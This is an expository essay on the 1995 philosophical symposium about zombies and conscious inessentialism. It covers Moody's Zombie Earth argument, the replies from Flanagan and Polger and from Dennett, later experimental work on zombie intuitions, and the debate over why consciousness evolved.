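# The 1995 zombie exchange in the Journal of Consciousness Studies: Dennett, Flanagan and Polger, and Güzeldere

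## Todd Moody's Zombie Earth and how the symposium arose

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imagined being that matches a conscious human in some specified respect, usually outward behaviour, but has no conscious experience. A zombie that touched a hot stove would pull its hand away and complain of pain, but feel none. In 1995 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a symposium on whether anyone can coherently conceive of a being that does everything we do without having any experience.

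Todd Moody (1994) argued in *Conversations with Zombies* that the language used on a whole planet of zombies would reveal that they were zombies. Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger (1995) replied in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* that it need not. Daniel Dennett (1995) held in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* that Moody, Flanagan and Polger had all failed to imagine the beings they described. In *Varieties of zombiehood*, Güven Güzeldere (1995) distinguished three kinds of zombie and compared the two replies to Moody.

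### The terms of the dispute

Much depends on how the zombie is supposed to match us. A behavioural duplicate matches us only in outward behaviour, so a robot would qualify if it joked and flinched exactly as a person does, whatever went on inside it. A functional duplicate also has our internal causal organisation. David Chalmers, on his web page *zombies on the web*, gives the example of a system with silicon chips where we have neurons. A physical duplicate matches us in every physical detail, as a particle-for-particle copy of you would.

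Zombies bear on two theories of mind. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. Polger, on his page *Manuscripts and Conference Papers*, compares memories with mousetraps. Anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, and if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, anything with that function is a memory. Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or fixed by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* illustrates it with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose God has created the whole physical universe. A physicalist has to say that God then had no more work to do to provide for consciousness.

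It matters whether zombies are conceivable because, if a functional duplicate of a person could lack consciousness, function alone does not define consciousness. If a physical duplicate could lack it, physicalism also faces a serious problem. A duplicate that only behaves like us poses much less of a problem, since a functionalist can say that it lacks experience because it works differently inside.

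To conceive of a zombie, in the sense that matters here, is to describe it in full without contradiction. Being able to imagine one at first glance is not enough. Someone who has never seen the proof that pi is irrational might feel able to imagine that a circle's circumference and diameter are in a ratio of two whole numbers, without noticing that this supposition contains a contradiction.

Even a successful description leaves open what sort of possibility it establishes. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, so a married bachelor is logically impossible. Something is metaphysically possible if it could really have been the case. Many philosophers hold, to take the standard example, that water could not have been anything other than H2O, even though the words "water is not H2O" contain no contradiction. Nomic possibility is narrower and covers only what the laws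 of nature allow. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible but not nomically possible. Flanagan and Polger distinguish all three from likelihood with the example of the Pope and Mother Teresa picnicking on the moon within the month. This will almost certainly not happen, but it is logically and metaphysically possible, and the moon landings showed that the laws of nature allow humans to get there. Flanagan and Polger treat logical and metaphysical possibility as more or less the same, though philosophers still disagree about whether they differ.

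The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the prehistory of the zombie idea to Descartes, who thought that a machine in human shape could be told apart from a person because it could not use language creatively or respond suitably in every situation. The question of a perfect imitation arose only in the nineteenth century, when scientists began to suppose that every physical event has a physical cause. Some thinkers who could not believe that consciousness was physical then adopted epiphenomenalism, the view that physical processes cause consciousness but consciousness has no effects. In 1931 G. F. Stout pointed out that if this were true, human bodies could have built the same bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism without anyone ever having had an experience, which he found incredible. Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" in 1970, and Robert Kirk's "Zombies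 vs. Materialists" (1974) was, as far as Chalmers knows, the first philosophical paper to discuss such beings at length and call them zombies.

### Conscious inessentialism

Moody's target was a thesis that Flanagan had named conscious inessentialism. Moody quotes the version in Flanagan's 1991 book *The Science of the Mind*: for any mental activity M in any cognitive domain D, even if we do M consciously, M "can in principle be done without these conscious accompaniments". Flanagan and Polger use the version in Flanagan's 1992 book *Consciousness Reconsidered*, which differs only in having "intelligent activity" instead of "mental activity".

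Neither paper mentions the change, but it makes the thesis easier to defend. Feeling a toothache is plausibly a mental activity, and it is hard to see how anyone could feel one without consciousness. Giving directions to the station is an intelligent activity, and it is at least arguable that this could be done without consciousness. Moody's argument applies to the thesis under either wording, since it is about what people say and which concepts they form.

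Both wordings of the thesis concern what could be done in principle. Unlike epiphenomenalism, the thesis does not imply that consciousness has no effect in us. A clock can keep time without a pendulum, but in clocks that have one, the pendulum helps keep time.

Moody presents the case for the thesis before attacking it. He points out that observation can establish at most that certain observable states regularly accompany consciousness, and that this correlation is contingent, meaning it might have been otherwise. He also cites a trend towards epiphenomenalism in cognitive psychology. Conscious experience accompanies recognising faces, solving problems and using language, but the processes that carry out these tasks increasingly seem to happen outside consciousness. He counts research in artificial intelligence as part of the same trend.

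He derives the possibility of zombies from the thesis. The only reason to think that some behaviour requires consciousness is that it seems to require mental activity, so if no mental activity requires consciousness, no behaviour does either. Natural selection works on behaviour, so an entire world of zombies could evolve. It would then seem that we could never tell whether visitors from another planet were zombies, because they could behave exactly as we do. He sets out to overturn this last consequence.

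### The argument from Zombie Earth

Suppose, then, a world much like ours whose people have no experience of any sort. They speak a language that looks like English, and Moody marks its mental words with a superscript z to show that they stand for the zombie's non-conscious counterpart of a mental state. A zombie who takes an umbrella because of the clouds has a belief-z that it will rain. Zombies can understand-z Chinese, in that they give the right answers to questions, but there is nothing it is like for them to understand it. Their natural science and mathematics could be very close to ours. The trouble starts with their philosophy, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

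1. Zombies who grew up among us might become glib in our talk about consciousness and dreams.
2. A world of zombies, with no conscious speakers to learn from, could not originate the concepts behind that talk.
3. The language of a zombie world would therefore have gaps where ours has concepts, and these gaps are a "mark of zombiehood" that shows in the speech community even if no individual shows it.
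4. So at the level of culture there are necessary behavioural differences between zombies and conscious beings, and at that level conscious inessentialism is false.

Moody's argument depends almost entirely on the second claim, which he supports with examples. One is dreaming. A zombie might wake-z with apparent memories-z that fit nothing else it believes-z, and its community might call this dreaming-z. Dennett had proposed in 1978 that human dreams could be explained in much the same way, as apparent memories that arise on waking. Moody remarks that zombie philosophers would find Dennett's position clear enough but would be puzzled-z by the ordinary human view that dreams are experiences we have while asleep. Zombies could therefore have dreams-z without having our philosophical problem about dreams.

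He finds a wider gap with the inverted spectrum, the old puzzle of whether the colour you see when you look at grass might be the colour I see when I look at a tomato, though we both call the grass green. The puzzle depends on a notion of "internal seeing", and he thinks zombies could make nothing of it. Even the human philosophers who dismiss it as a pseudo-problem understand what they are dismissing. His best illustration comes from the *Terminator* films, which sometimes show the robot's view of the world with readouts of distance and velocity along the bottom of the screen. Human audiences follow this at once because they can conceive of looking at the readouts while also looking at the world. To a zombie audience the device would make no sense-z. (Moody credits the example to Jonathan Shear, who also noticed that if the Terminator is itself a zombie-like automaton, the device makes no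 sense in the film either.)

The zombies would also fail to understand the problem of other minds, which asks how anyone can know that other people have experiences. They might pose an "other zombies" problem, asking whether there are beings whose experience-z comes with a further quality that zombies cannot fathom-z. Moody thinks this would be unlikely to occur to them before they met us.

Moody's examples are vivid, but they seem to assume, without argument, that a community can originate the concept of experience only if its members have experiences. Humans have come up with concepts of ghosts and of phlogiston, a substance chemists once invoked to explain burning, though neither exists. Experience may be a special case, but Moody would then need to explain why. Flanagan and Polger's reply addresses this point directly.

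Moody's description of the zombies also shifts. At the start of the paper a zombie is "behaviourally indiscernible" from a human, but the inhabitants of the zombie world behave in ways that are only "very similar to ours". Only the second description allows zombies to differ from us in what they say about dreams, and Dennett's complaint against Moody starts from this inconsistency.

Moody is more cautious about detecting zombies than the phrase "mark of zombiehood" suggests. He thinks that lacking a philosophy of internal seeing would not by itself prove that visitors were zombies. We would grow more suspicious if we tried to explain the problem to them and failed, but our evidence would come from interpreting what they say, and natural science could not help. This is slightly at odds with his concession that zombies raised among us might learn to talk about consciousness. He would presumably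 answer that such zombies only imitate our talk, but then a visitor who imitated it quickly enough would pass the test.

Moody then argues that if human scientists completed what they took to be the full explanation of consciousness and gave it to their zombie colleagues, who use the same methods, the zombies would still have no inkling-z of what it was meant to explain. Kirk had written that materialism, which here amounts to physicalism, could hardly survive the logical possibility of zombies, given that we are sentient. Moody instead recommends agnosticism, saying we are not entitled to insist that materialism is true or to reject its rivals in advance. He also dismisses the compromise that reality has physical and subjective aspects as "mostly hand waving". The paper ends by suggesting that mystics stand to the rest of us roughly as we stand to the zombies, and that we might be zombies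 ourselves.

### From a five-page paper to a symposium

Polger recalls that he and Flanagan circulated their response to several philosophers they were corresponding with. Some of these philosophers replied to Moody and to the circulated paper, and the journal's editors eventually gave the exchange a special issue. Peter Webster gives a compatible account in his introduction to an online copy of Tart (1995), *Yes, We Are Zombies, But We Can Become Conscious!*, tracing the symposium to a lively debate about Moody's paper in the journal's online forum.

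The symposium appeared in volume 2, number 4, on pages 312 to 372. The contents page from the publisher, Imprint Academic, lists a one-page introduction by Keith Sutherland, eleven commentaries and a closing reply by Moody, "Why zombies won't stay dead", which at eight pages is longer than his original paper. Polger counts twelve responses, probably including Moody's reply, and says that five explicitly address his and Flanagan's article.

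The contributors named in Sutherland's introduction, *Zombie earth* (1995), did not all mean the same thing by "zombie". The computer scientist John McCarthy (1995), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, argued that anything that behaved like a human would need at least a "pseudo-consciousness", which would share the observable qualities of real consciousness. Selmer Bringsjord also thought that zombies would be indistinguishable from us. The psychologist Charles Tart took up Moody's last line and reported, after decades of research and meditation, that ordinary waking life is zombie-like compared with a more awake state. He conceded that he was not using the word in Moody's sense, since he thinks, plans and feels pain like anyone else.

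Flanagan and Polger wrote to defend conscious inessentialism against Moody. Dennett credits them with catching several of Moody's lapses "in careful detail" before he accuses them of making the same mistake. Güzeldere did not side with Moody either. He calls the argument against conscious inessentialism and physicalism invalid, then sets out where Dennett agrees and disagrees with Flanagan and Polger. An anthology later reprinted Dennett's paper, and a reader who finds it there could easily think the exchange set Dennett against three allies who believed in zombies.

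## Would zombies talk about experience as we do?

To refute Moody's claim that a world of zombies could not originate our concepts of experience, Flanagan and Polger describe how zombies might come to talk as we do. They first reduce his argument to three lines, roughly as follows:

1. If conscious inessentialism is true, nobody could tell zombies from conscious creatures.
2. But we could tell that the inhabitants of Zombie Earth are zombies.
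3. So conscious inessentialism is false, or needs qualifying.

The argument is valid. Its form is modus tollens: if A then B, but not B, so not A. Flanagan and Polger think both premises are false.

Against the first premise, Flanagan and Polger point out that conscious inessentialism concerns what a creature could do without consciousness, not whether anyone could detect that consciousness was missing. If a zombie world happened never to develop any talk of dreams, we could identify its inhabitants as zombies, though they could in principle have talked about dreams. This is correct, but it does not refute Moody. He claims that zombies *could not* originate these concepts, and originating a concept is surely an intelligent activity. If no zombie could do it, conscious inessentialism is false, whether or not we could detect zombies. Moody's argument therefore depends almost entirely on the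 second premise.

Flanagan and Polger agree that zombies with no mental vocabulary would probably be recognizable as zombies. But Moody's argument requires that zombies could not develop this vocabulary, so one coherent story in which they do is enough to refute it, and Flanagan and Polger give several.

### How zombies might come to say "seeing" and "dream"

Zombies can detect trees without experiencing them, and they notice that other zombies sometimes walk into trees. They invent a warning, "Watch out!", which makes a zombie turn until its photoreceptors detect the tree and it changes course. They eventually call having their photoreceptors pointed the right way "seeing". We could not discover by listening to them that this is only seeing-z.

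Flanagan and Polger explain zombies' talk of dreams in a similar way. Zombies recharge at night and call this "sleep". The recharging is irregular, and their speech centres stay partly active. In the morning they report the sequence of activity as a narrative and call the report a "dream". Flanagan and Polger's example involves a tree, someone called Jane, and sex on a limb. Such reports might be useful, since other zombies could learn from them how well the recharging went or what behaviour to expect. The words need not come from culture either, because evolution produces by-products and lucky accidents as well as adaptations, and could have given zombies an innate language with slots for such shorthand.

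These stories weaken Moody's argument less than they first appear to, because he had already allowed zombies a word for dreaming-z. But he denied that they would share our philosophical puzzles, so the stories about zombie philosophers matter more.

Moody expected zombie philosophers to find our debate about dreams baffling. Flanagan and Polger reply that zombies would have the same debate. The zombies would ask whether "dreams" happen during sleep or are reports that arise on waking, and they would notice that the reports describe much that a "nice zombie" would not do in daylight.

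Flanagan and Polger construct a zombie version of the inverted spectrum using two crossed pathways. In a normal zombie, light of a certain wavelength produces an internal state that disposes it to say "that object is green". In the inverted zombie, the same light produces the state that leads other zombies to say "red", but a second crossing makes this state cause the word "green". The inverted zombie therefore says "green" whenever its neighbours do, though its internal state differs from theirs. Zombie philosophers could wonder which of their neighbours have crossed pathways, and they could understand the question without Moody's "internal seeing".

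I doubt this puzzle would sound quite like ours. A zombie could settle it by tracing the pathways, but humans who take the inverted spectrum seriously often deny that any examination of the brain would settle it. Flanagan and Polger do not explain how zombies would come to say that.

Their account of the problem of other minds is better. A zombie philosopher has no reason to believe-z that she is a zombie. She calls herself "conscious", meaning partly that she has dreams-z and sight-z. She has learned that her own "dreams" are reports of activity in her speech centre during sleep. She can then wonder whether her neighbours' reports have the same source or whether her neighbours just come to say things on waking. She might well phrase this as whether they are "conscious" like her or "zombies". Any creature that knows something about its own workings can wonder whether others work the same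 way, so the question could occur to zombies before they met us, though Moody thought this unlikely.

Moody could still object that a zombie who says "dream" means dream-z, so the zombies have not originated "these exact concepts". That is true but does not help him, because he promised a mark of zombiehood that would show in what a community says, and this difference in meaning never affects what anyone says.

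### Exactly as likely?

Dennett thinks Flanagan and Polger repeat Moody's mistake through a concession in their reply. They allow that it is "highly unlikely", even "implausible to the extreme", that mental vocabulary would evolve among Moody's zombies, and insist only that it is possible. Dennett argues that if zombies are our behavioural twins and we were likely to develop such vocabulary, "it must be exactly as likely that zombies do".

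He is right about twins in the strict sense. Suppose each of us has a zombie doppelgänger who behaves exactly as we do. When the first human reported a dream, that person's double would have made the same sounds, so the zombies' vocabulary is no more improbable than ours.

But not every Zombie Earth is like this. Moody's zombies need only behave in ways "very similar to ours", and Flanagan and Polger distinguish a Zombie Earth that we stipulate from one that develops by evolution. Zombies who evolved on their own planet need not be copies of us. Whether they came to talk about dreams would depend on how their brains worked and on accidents of their history, and they might well be less likely to do so than we were. If "highly unlikely" refers to these zombies, there is no contradiction.

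Flanagan and Polger do not keep to this reading. They introduce Zombie Earth as a place where each of us has a doppelgänger, and later say that it differs from Earth *only* in that its inhabitants are zombies. On that description, their concession is a mistake. They move between two descriptions of the zombies without noticing, though this seems to me a smaller fault than the one Dennett alleges. It also doesn't weaken their case against Moody, which gets stronger if zombies are as likely as we are to talk about experience.

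Dennett could also reply that if physical causes in our brains are enough to explain why we talk about experience, then zombies with brains organised like ours would be just as prone to such talk, even if they had evolved separately. Only a difference in organisation could make the talk less likely, since lacking experience would not do so by itself.

McCarthy objects that Moody's zombies behave like humans on one page and are puzzled by human consciousness two pages later. He suggests that a real Moody zombie would behave as though it understood consciousness as well as Moody does. Moody might answer that he meant the first description only as a starting point, to show that it fails for a whole culture, and that his mark of zombiehood applies to communities, not individuals. But a community's puzzlement consists of individuals saying puzzled things, and Moody still has to explain why creatures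 otherwise like us would say them. Their lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation, because the dispute is about whether that lack would affect what they say.

In *Twilight of the Zombies*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd defines zombies as speaking "Zombish", a language that matches English word for word but whose mental terms refer to something else. He asks whether *every* such term can have a consistent zombie meaning. Flanagan and Polger supplied one for "seeing" and one for "dream", but other words may be harder. For example, a zombie might call a press conference to announce that it has discovered a new element, "Zombesium". Discovering something arguably requires noticing it, and zombies notice nothing, but if the zombie did not discover the element, it is unclear who else could have. Lloyd leaves open whether all the terms can have consistent meanings. If they can, zombies are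 logically possible and no conversation could expose one, but if some cannot, zombies are impossible.

### How people imagine zombies

Dennett's accusation extends well beyond Moody and his critics. He says he has never seen an argument for the difference between zombies and conscious beings that avoided this sort of mistake, and he thinks the whole tradition "would die overnight" if philosophers stopped mis-imagining zombies. He admits that he cannot prove this a priori. Part of his claim is psychological, that people who think they are imagining a zombie are usually imagining something else. His evidence in 1995 was thin, consisting of the arguments he had read and a test of one such mistake on his students, which he mentions only in passing. He expected them to be tempted to think that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but would not be upset by memories of pain.

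Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, quote Dennett's accusation and suggest why competent people might fail to stick to their own definition. When we hear a word, we automatically assume the features that usually go with it. Someone who hears "tomato" assumes it is red unless told it is green. When one of a word's related senses is far more familiar than the others, its associations persist even where the context rules them out. Fischer and Sytsma call this linguistic salience bias. The philosopher's zombie lacks experience, as the film monster does, but it doesn't have a rotting body or eat people. Because we usually meet these features together, we find it hard to keep one and drop the others.

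They tested this with three studies of how people use the word, four surveys and an experiment. In one usage study, described in their *Supplementary Materials for Zombie Intuitions*, two coders sorted 500 sentences from a large collection of American English. Of the uses they could classify, about 81% had the horror-film sense and 0.3% the philosophical one. The 79 respondents to one survey rated rotting bodies and being "dead inside" as typical of zombies. The 213 respondents to another found it highly plausible that beings with bodies and behaviour like ours would be conscious. So the word "zombie" suggests that experience is absent, although the rest of the philosopher's description suggests that it is present.

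In a preliminary study, Fischer and Sytsma asked people directly whether zombies are conceivable. A quarter of participants were neutral both on whether the case was conceivable and on whether it was contradictory, and another quarter gave inconsistent answers, for instance that it was both. They therefore used a different test in the main experiment, one Chalmers had proposed, in which you imagine a situation, suppose that it is actual, and judge what would be true in it.

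Participants read about future scientists who scan a person and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy has the same body and brain and behaves the same way, but "all is dark inside". The text called the copy a "zombie" for some participants and a "duplicate" for others. Participants then rated statements about the copy on a scale from 1 to 7. Fischer and Sytsma recruited them through Google advertisements for a free personality test and accepted only native English speakers raised in North America with little or no training in philosophy. Of the 638 who qualified, 247 passed the attention and comprehension checks.

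Participants counted as conceiving of a zombie only if they also accepted that the copy had a body like the original's and behaved the same way. That left 188 people, 93 in the zombie group and 95 in the duplicate group. The table shows the percentage who denied that the copy was conscious, for each wording of the question.

| Statement that participants rejected | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
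| It would be capable of conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

The differences for the first three statements are statistically significant, though the first only narrowly, and the difference for the fourth is not. In the larger sample of 247, people who had read "zombie" were also more willing to accept typical monster features, such as a rotting body or a slow walk and a lifeless face, even though they had just read that the creature behaved like an ordinary person. The effect was small, but these participants accepted features that the definition excludes, which is the kind of mistake Dennett describes.

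Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies among laypeople, and that most laypeople cannot conceive of one even at first glance. The second conclusion is much less well supported, because only the phrase "all is dark inside" told participants that the copy in the story lacked experience. Liu (2022) objects in *All is Dark Inside* that nothing in the story tells readers what the metaphor is about, and that "dark" can also mean sinister or gloomy. One of Fischer and Sytsma's own surveys supports her. Respondents tended to find it plausible that beings who are alive but "dark inside" *are* conscious, perhaps because they pictured beings full of bad thoughts. Liu suggests writing instead that, when it comes to the copy's mind, "the lights are on but nobody is home".

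Fischer and Sytsma used a metaphor because, if they had written that the copy has no experience, participants could have repeated this back without thinking about the rest of the story. They also cite a 2014 study by Peressini that described such cases literally, and only 8% and 12% of students gave the corresponding answers. Liu replies that those students may have been judging what the laws of nature allow, which is not what the zombie argument is about.

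The word "duplicate" may not be neutral either. In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish (2022), a physicalist, welcomes the result but suspects that people who read "duplicate" imagine a copy along with whatever normally accompanies its physical properties. To conceive of a zombie, they would have to imagine the physical properties alone, rather as one might try to imagine a duplicate of fire that does not burn. He adds that even a perfect survey would show only how people think of consciousness, and they might be wrong.

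Chalmers (2022) raises a more basic objection in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*. He says he would answer that a zombie duplicate of him would not be conscious, by definition, but that an ordinary duplicate would be, because it would be conscious in any world much like ours. So the best-known defender of the conceivability of zombies might easily have given the majority answer in the duplicate group. The relevant question is whether a *non-conscious* duplicate is conceivable, and he thinks neither version of the experiment addresses it.

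I think the experiment gives Dennett some support about untrained people, since a word can evidently change what they imagine. We learn much less from it about philosophers. Fischer and Sytsma cite a survey in which about 60% of professional philosophers called zombies conceivable and 16% did not. They argue that the bias distorts these answers too, because other studies have found similar effects in philosophers. It may well have influenced some of them. But a careful philosopher can avoid the word "zombie", write "physical duplicate without experience" instead, and check that description for a contradiction. We can't tell whether it contains one from the first impressions of the public, whether of 20% or 40%.

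### What it would take to conceive of one

The economist Allin Cottrell (1999), writing in the same journal as the original symposium, asked what a careful philosopher would have to do to conceive of a zombie. He accepts that Chalmers never makes the mistake Dennett found in others. But he argues that someone can repeat the words "normal behaviour, nothing inside" with perfect consistency without conceiving of anything.

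Cottrell starts with easier cases. To conceive of a unicorn, we combine a white horse with a horn, and we can check that they fit together by drawing a picture. A man who behaves normally but has a skull full of sawdust is harder to conceive of, because what we know about brains rules him out. Still, we could make a film about him, with a blank brain scan and an astonished surgeon. In both cases, anyone who claims there is a hidden contradiction should have to point it out.

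Cottrell argues that the zombie allows no such check, because a film about one would look exactly like a film about an ordinary person. The film couldn't even give the zombie a glassy stare, since zombies are supposed to look just like us. Describing the zombie as "all dark inside" doesn't help either, because darkness is itself something we experience, as when we look into a coal cellar. Cottrell made this complaint more than twenty years before Fischer and Sytsma used the phrase in their experiment. He proposes a rock as a better model of having nothing inside, but finds it unclear how to combine the inside of a rock with the outside of a person. He concludes that both sides should share the burden of proof, so believers in zombies have to keep describing them until we can judge whether the idea makes sense.

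Cottrell then imagines a partial zombie, a man who gets all the usual information through his eyes but has no visual experience. Unlike a proper zombie, this man sometimes says so. Looking out of his window, he describes lemon-yellow and russet leaves, long shadows on the grass, and bricks that remind him of a childhood paintbox. Then he adds that he can't really *see* any of it as he used to and is merely "registering" it. Cottrell, like Dennett, finds he could not believe the last remark and would suspect that the man had a strange delusion.

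In a second version, you wake up with no sensory experience, but you still receive all the information from your senses. Do you first notice the smell of coffee, or the absence of smells? You still sniff and say "Aah". Does that seem natural, or like a pointless tic?

These cases are harder to imagine than one might expect, but I don't think they show that zombies are inconceivable. Whether we would believe the man at the window depends on our evidence, and a story can be coherent even if nobody in it has reason to believe it. The waking case depends on what *you* would notice, although Cottrell himself says that conceiving of a zombie cannot mean imagining what it is like to be one. A defender of zombies can reply that a full zombie has no point of view from which anything could seem missing. The cases do show that the short formula leaves out much of what we would have to imagine.

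Cottrell also suggests why zombies seem conceivable. We easily suppose that a thermostat, or the photocell that opens a grocery door, processes information without experience. Or we think of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can make some discriminations in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. We then extend these cases to a whole person without working through the details. Cottrell says he once thought he could conceive of zombies himself, largely because of blindsight, and came to accept Dennett's view only gradually and after much resistance.

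## The evolutionary argument: what does consciousness add?

Flanagan and Polger defended the possibility of zombies both to refute Moody and to raise a question about evolution. If creatures as intelligent as we are could have done without consciousness, why are we conscious? They call this the hardest problem in consciousness studies. Chalmers, Thomas Nagel and others think the hardest problem is how brain states could give rise to experience, but Flanagan and Polger consider that problem no harder than their own.

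Flanagan and Polger ask what advantage our ancestors gained from being conscious, and they use a distinction from Flanagan's 1992 book to frame the question. A system is *informationally sensitive* to something if it registers it and uses the information, and *experientially sensitive* if it also consciously experiences it. A smoke detector is informationally sensitive to smoke, and someone who wakes up and smells burning is experientially sensitive to it as well. Zombies have only informational sensitivity.

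### Four explanations that Flanagan and Polger reject

The brain does many things at once, but conscious thought seems to deal with one thing at a time. One common proposal is that this stream of consciousness gives the brain's control centre only the most important information. Flanagan and Polger accept that this might solve a real problem of information overload. But the proposal explains only why the brain selects some information, not why the selected information is conscious. Computers that process information in parallel use it all the time without being conscious of it.

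Pain looks more promising, because it protects us from injury. Dennett had written that the alarm system of pain fibres is clearly a benefit, but asked why pains have to hurt so much and why a loud bell "in the mind's ear" wouldn't do instead. But even that bell would be an experience. Flanagan and Polger ask why evolution did not simply connect sensors for heat, or for imminent loss of blood, to the right movements. They think Dennett had no good answer to his own question or to theirs.

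Dennett had treated the usefulness of lust as too obvious to need defending, since creatures that want sex tend to leave more offspring. But he had also remarked that there is almost nothing sexy, in human terms, about the sex lives of flowers and oysters. Flanagan and Polger add the luna moth, whose males fly for miles to a mate after sensing her pheromones. Why should a moth that consciously smells the pheromones and feels lust do any better than one that detects them unconsciously and starts flying?

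Flanagan and Polger argue that learning does not need consciousness, because computers learn without awareness and people often do too. They are answering a possible objection that inborn responses cover only standard dangers and mates, so an animal might need to feel pain or lust to learn the peculiarities of its own surroundings. In their example, you must pick up a hot object and throw it away to save your group, although its temperature gives the usual signal to run.

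Flanagan and Polger object each time, in much the same way, that an unconscious mechanism could have done the job. But their examples concern "how we might have worked", and they suspect that in humans consciousness does help with learning and influence behaviour and thought. Flanagan had already written that consciousness might be essential to our particular type of intelligent life even if other intelligent creatures could do without it.

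This qualification makes their test look too strict. Octopuses carry oxygen in their blood with a different protein from our haemoglobin, but carrying oxygen is still part of the reason we have haemoglobin. Similarly, if consciousness helps humans to learn, this could be part of the reason it evolved, even though computers learn without it. Natural selection can act only on the variants that arise, and there may never have been any zombies for our ancestors to compete with. Flanagan and Polger come close to this point when they ask whether there were zombie hominids who lost the struggle to survive, and if not, why not. But they are right that something is missing, because nobody in the exchange explains how feeling, as distinct from the information processing that goes with it, helps anyone to learn.

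Consciousness might also be a by-product. The thump of a heart is a by-product of pumping blood, but it can still have effects, as when a doctor hears from it that a valve is leaking. So consciousness could have effects even if it brought no advantage of its own. In a later paper, which Polger summarises on *Manuscripts and Conference Papers*, Flanagan and Polger argue that dreams, for example, might not be adaptations, but that this is less damaging to the view that consciousness has effects than people have supposed. In a later chapter on the subject, very different in tone from the 1995 exchange, Polger aims to help people study the evolution of consciousness without worrying that it is "unduly mysterious".

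David Hodgson, an Australian judge who also wrote philosophy, objected that he had already offered a good theory. He held that consciousness lets an organism weigh inconclusive reasons that have no common measure, and choose between alternatives that the laws of nature leave open. Consciousness would then do something no mechanism could, but only if the laws do leave such alternatives open.

### Dennett's account of why pain hurts

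Dennett answers the challenge with the zimbo, a creature he had introduced in 1991. A zimbo is a zombie that also has informational states about its own states. It can believe-z that the stove is hot, and also believe-z that it has this belief-z. Any zombie that behaves exactly as we do must be a zimbo, because much of our behaviour depends on reflecting on our own thoughts. Dennett illustrates this with the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden candidate to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The judge can ask what it was like to answer the last question, and then what it is like to think about that, and a zombie could keep answering such questions only if it were a zimbo.

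His explanation of pain then goes roughly as follows:

1. Simple creatures have damage sensors connected directly to protective movements, and we have inherited these connections.
2. In creatures as complex as we are, other aims can override the alarm.
3. The alarm and these other aims therefore pull against each other, and this "tug-of-war" leaves many traces. We reflect on how awful the pain is, complain about it, want to change our ways or take revenge, and form memories, some of them false, of how it felt.
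4. The hurting consists of all these effects and their further effects, with no separate feeling left over.
5. A zimbo would have every one of them, so zimboes would also wonder-z why their pains have to hurt.

The contest in the third step comes from Dennett's Multiple Drafts Model. According to this theory, many brain processes simultaneously interpret what is happening and compete for influence, and there is no central place where the results become conscious.

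Suppose a zombie as simple as a moth touches a hot stove. Its sensors register the heat, it pulls its limb back, and nothing further happens.

Suppose a zimbo stumbles in the kitchen while carrying a child, and puts out a hand that lands on the hot stove. Its arm starts to pull away, but without the support it would drop the child, so it leans on the stove for another second until it regains its balance. Then it swears and runs its hand under the cold tap. At dinner it tells everyone about the burn and makes it sound worse than it was. For weeks it keeps clear of the stove, and it may lie awake-z wondering-z why pain has to be so horrible.

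A person would do all of this too, but Flanagan and Polger would say that only the person is in pain. Dennett would say that they have drawn the contrast in the wrong place, because the moth-like zombie lacks something that we and the zimbo both have.

Dennett makes the same reply about lust. He sees no reason to believe that luna moths feel lust, and no evolutionary reason why they should. Their sex drive is simple, whereas zimboes would be as absorbed in sexual fantasies as we are. He thinks Flanagan and Polger's example encourages people to picture a zombie as something like a moth and then notice, correctly, that more goes on inside us than inside a moth.

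Dennett says that insects "and even most mammals" do not find sex sexy or wonder why pain has to hurt. Many people will find this account hard to accept, even if they readily believe that a dog does not wonder about pain. If reflection, complaint and resentment are a large part of hurting, a dog with a broken leg hurts much less than we would. Dennett could reply that a dog also has conflicting aims and lasting memories, so its pain can hurt to some degree.

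Dennett stresses that his account would serve "exactly as well" for zimboes. He regards this as a strength, because zimboes then have everything that Flanagan and Polger asked him to explain. Flanagan and Polger can take it as an admission that the account doesn't explain feeling, since it also fits a creature that feels nothing. Who is right depends on whether a zimbo really does feel nothing.

### What would a zimbo be missing?

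Dennett uses zimboes to pose a dilemma for believers in zombies. If zimboes are conscious, the idea of a zombie contradicts itself, since some zombies would be conscious. If they are not, the word "consciousness" does not refer to anything familiar. Dennett calls it a "player to be named later", a phrase borrowed from sports trades.

The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies*, defends the idea that zimboes have everything we ordinarily mean by experience. He takes up Ned Block's notion of "ersatz pain", a state that does everything pain does but without the feeling. A zombie with ersatz pain strongly wants it to stop. The pain can be slight or agonising, and the worse it gets, the harder it is to think about anything else. It seems to come from some part of the body, perhaps "somewhere in the knee area" or even a limb that is no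 longer there. It comes and goes. Torturers can use it to get what they want. (Strictly, each of these mental words should carry a mark like Moody's z.)

McDermott then imagines that you tell a zombie its inner life is empty. The zombie asks whether colours would be more vibrant, or Brahms more beautiful, if it were like you. You have to say no, because everything already seems-z to it just as it would seem if it were conscious. McDermott concludes that a fully worked-out concept of a zombie is the concept of a person.

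This seriously challenges the view that zombies are easy to imagine. It also rules out some ways of picturing them, such as a zombie that sees only a blank and guesses what is in front of it. But a defender of zombies can accept everything in the conversation. The zombie cannot understand what it lacks because all its judgements about itself are wrong in the same way. The defender will also deny that consciousness is unfamiliar, since nothing is more familiar than the feeling of a burnt hand.

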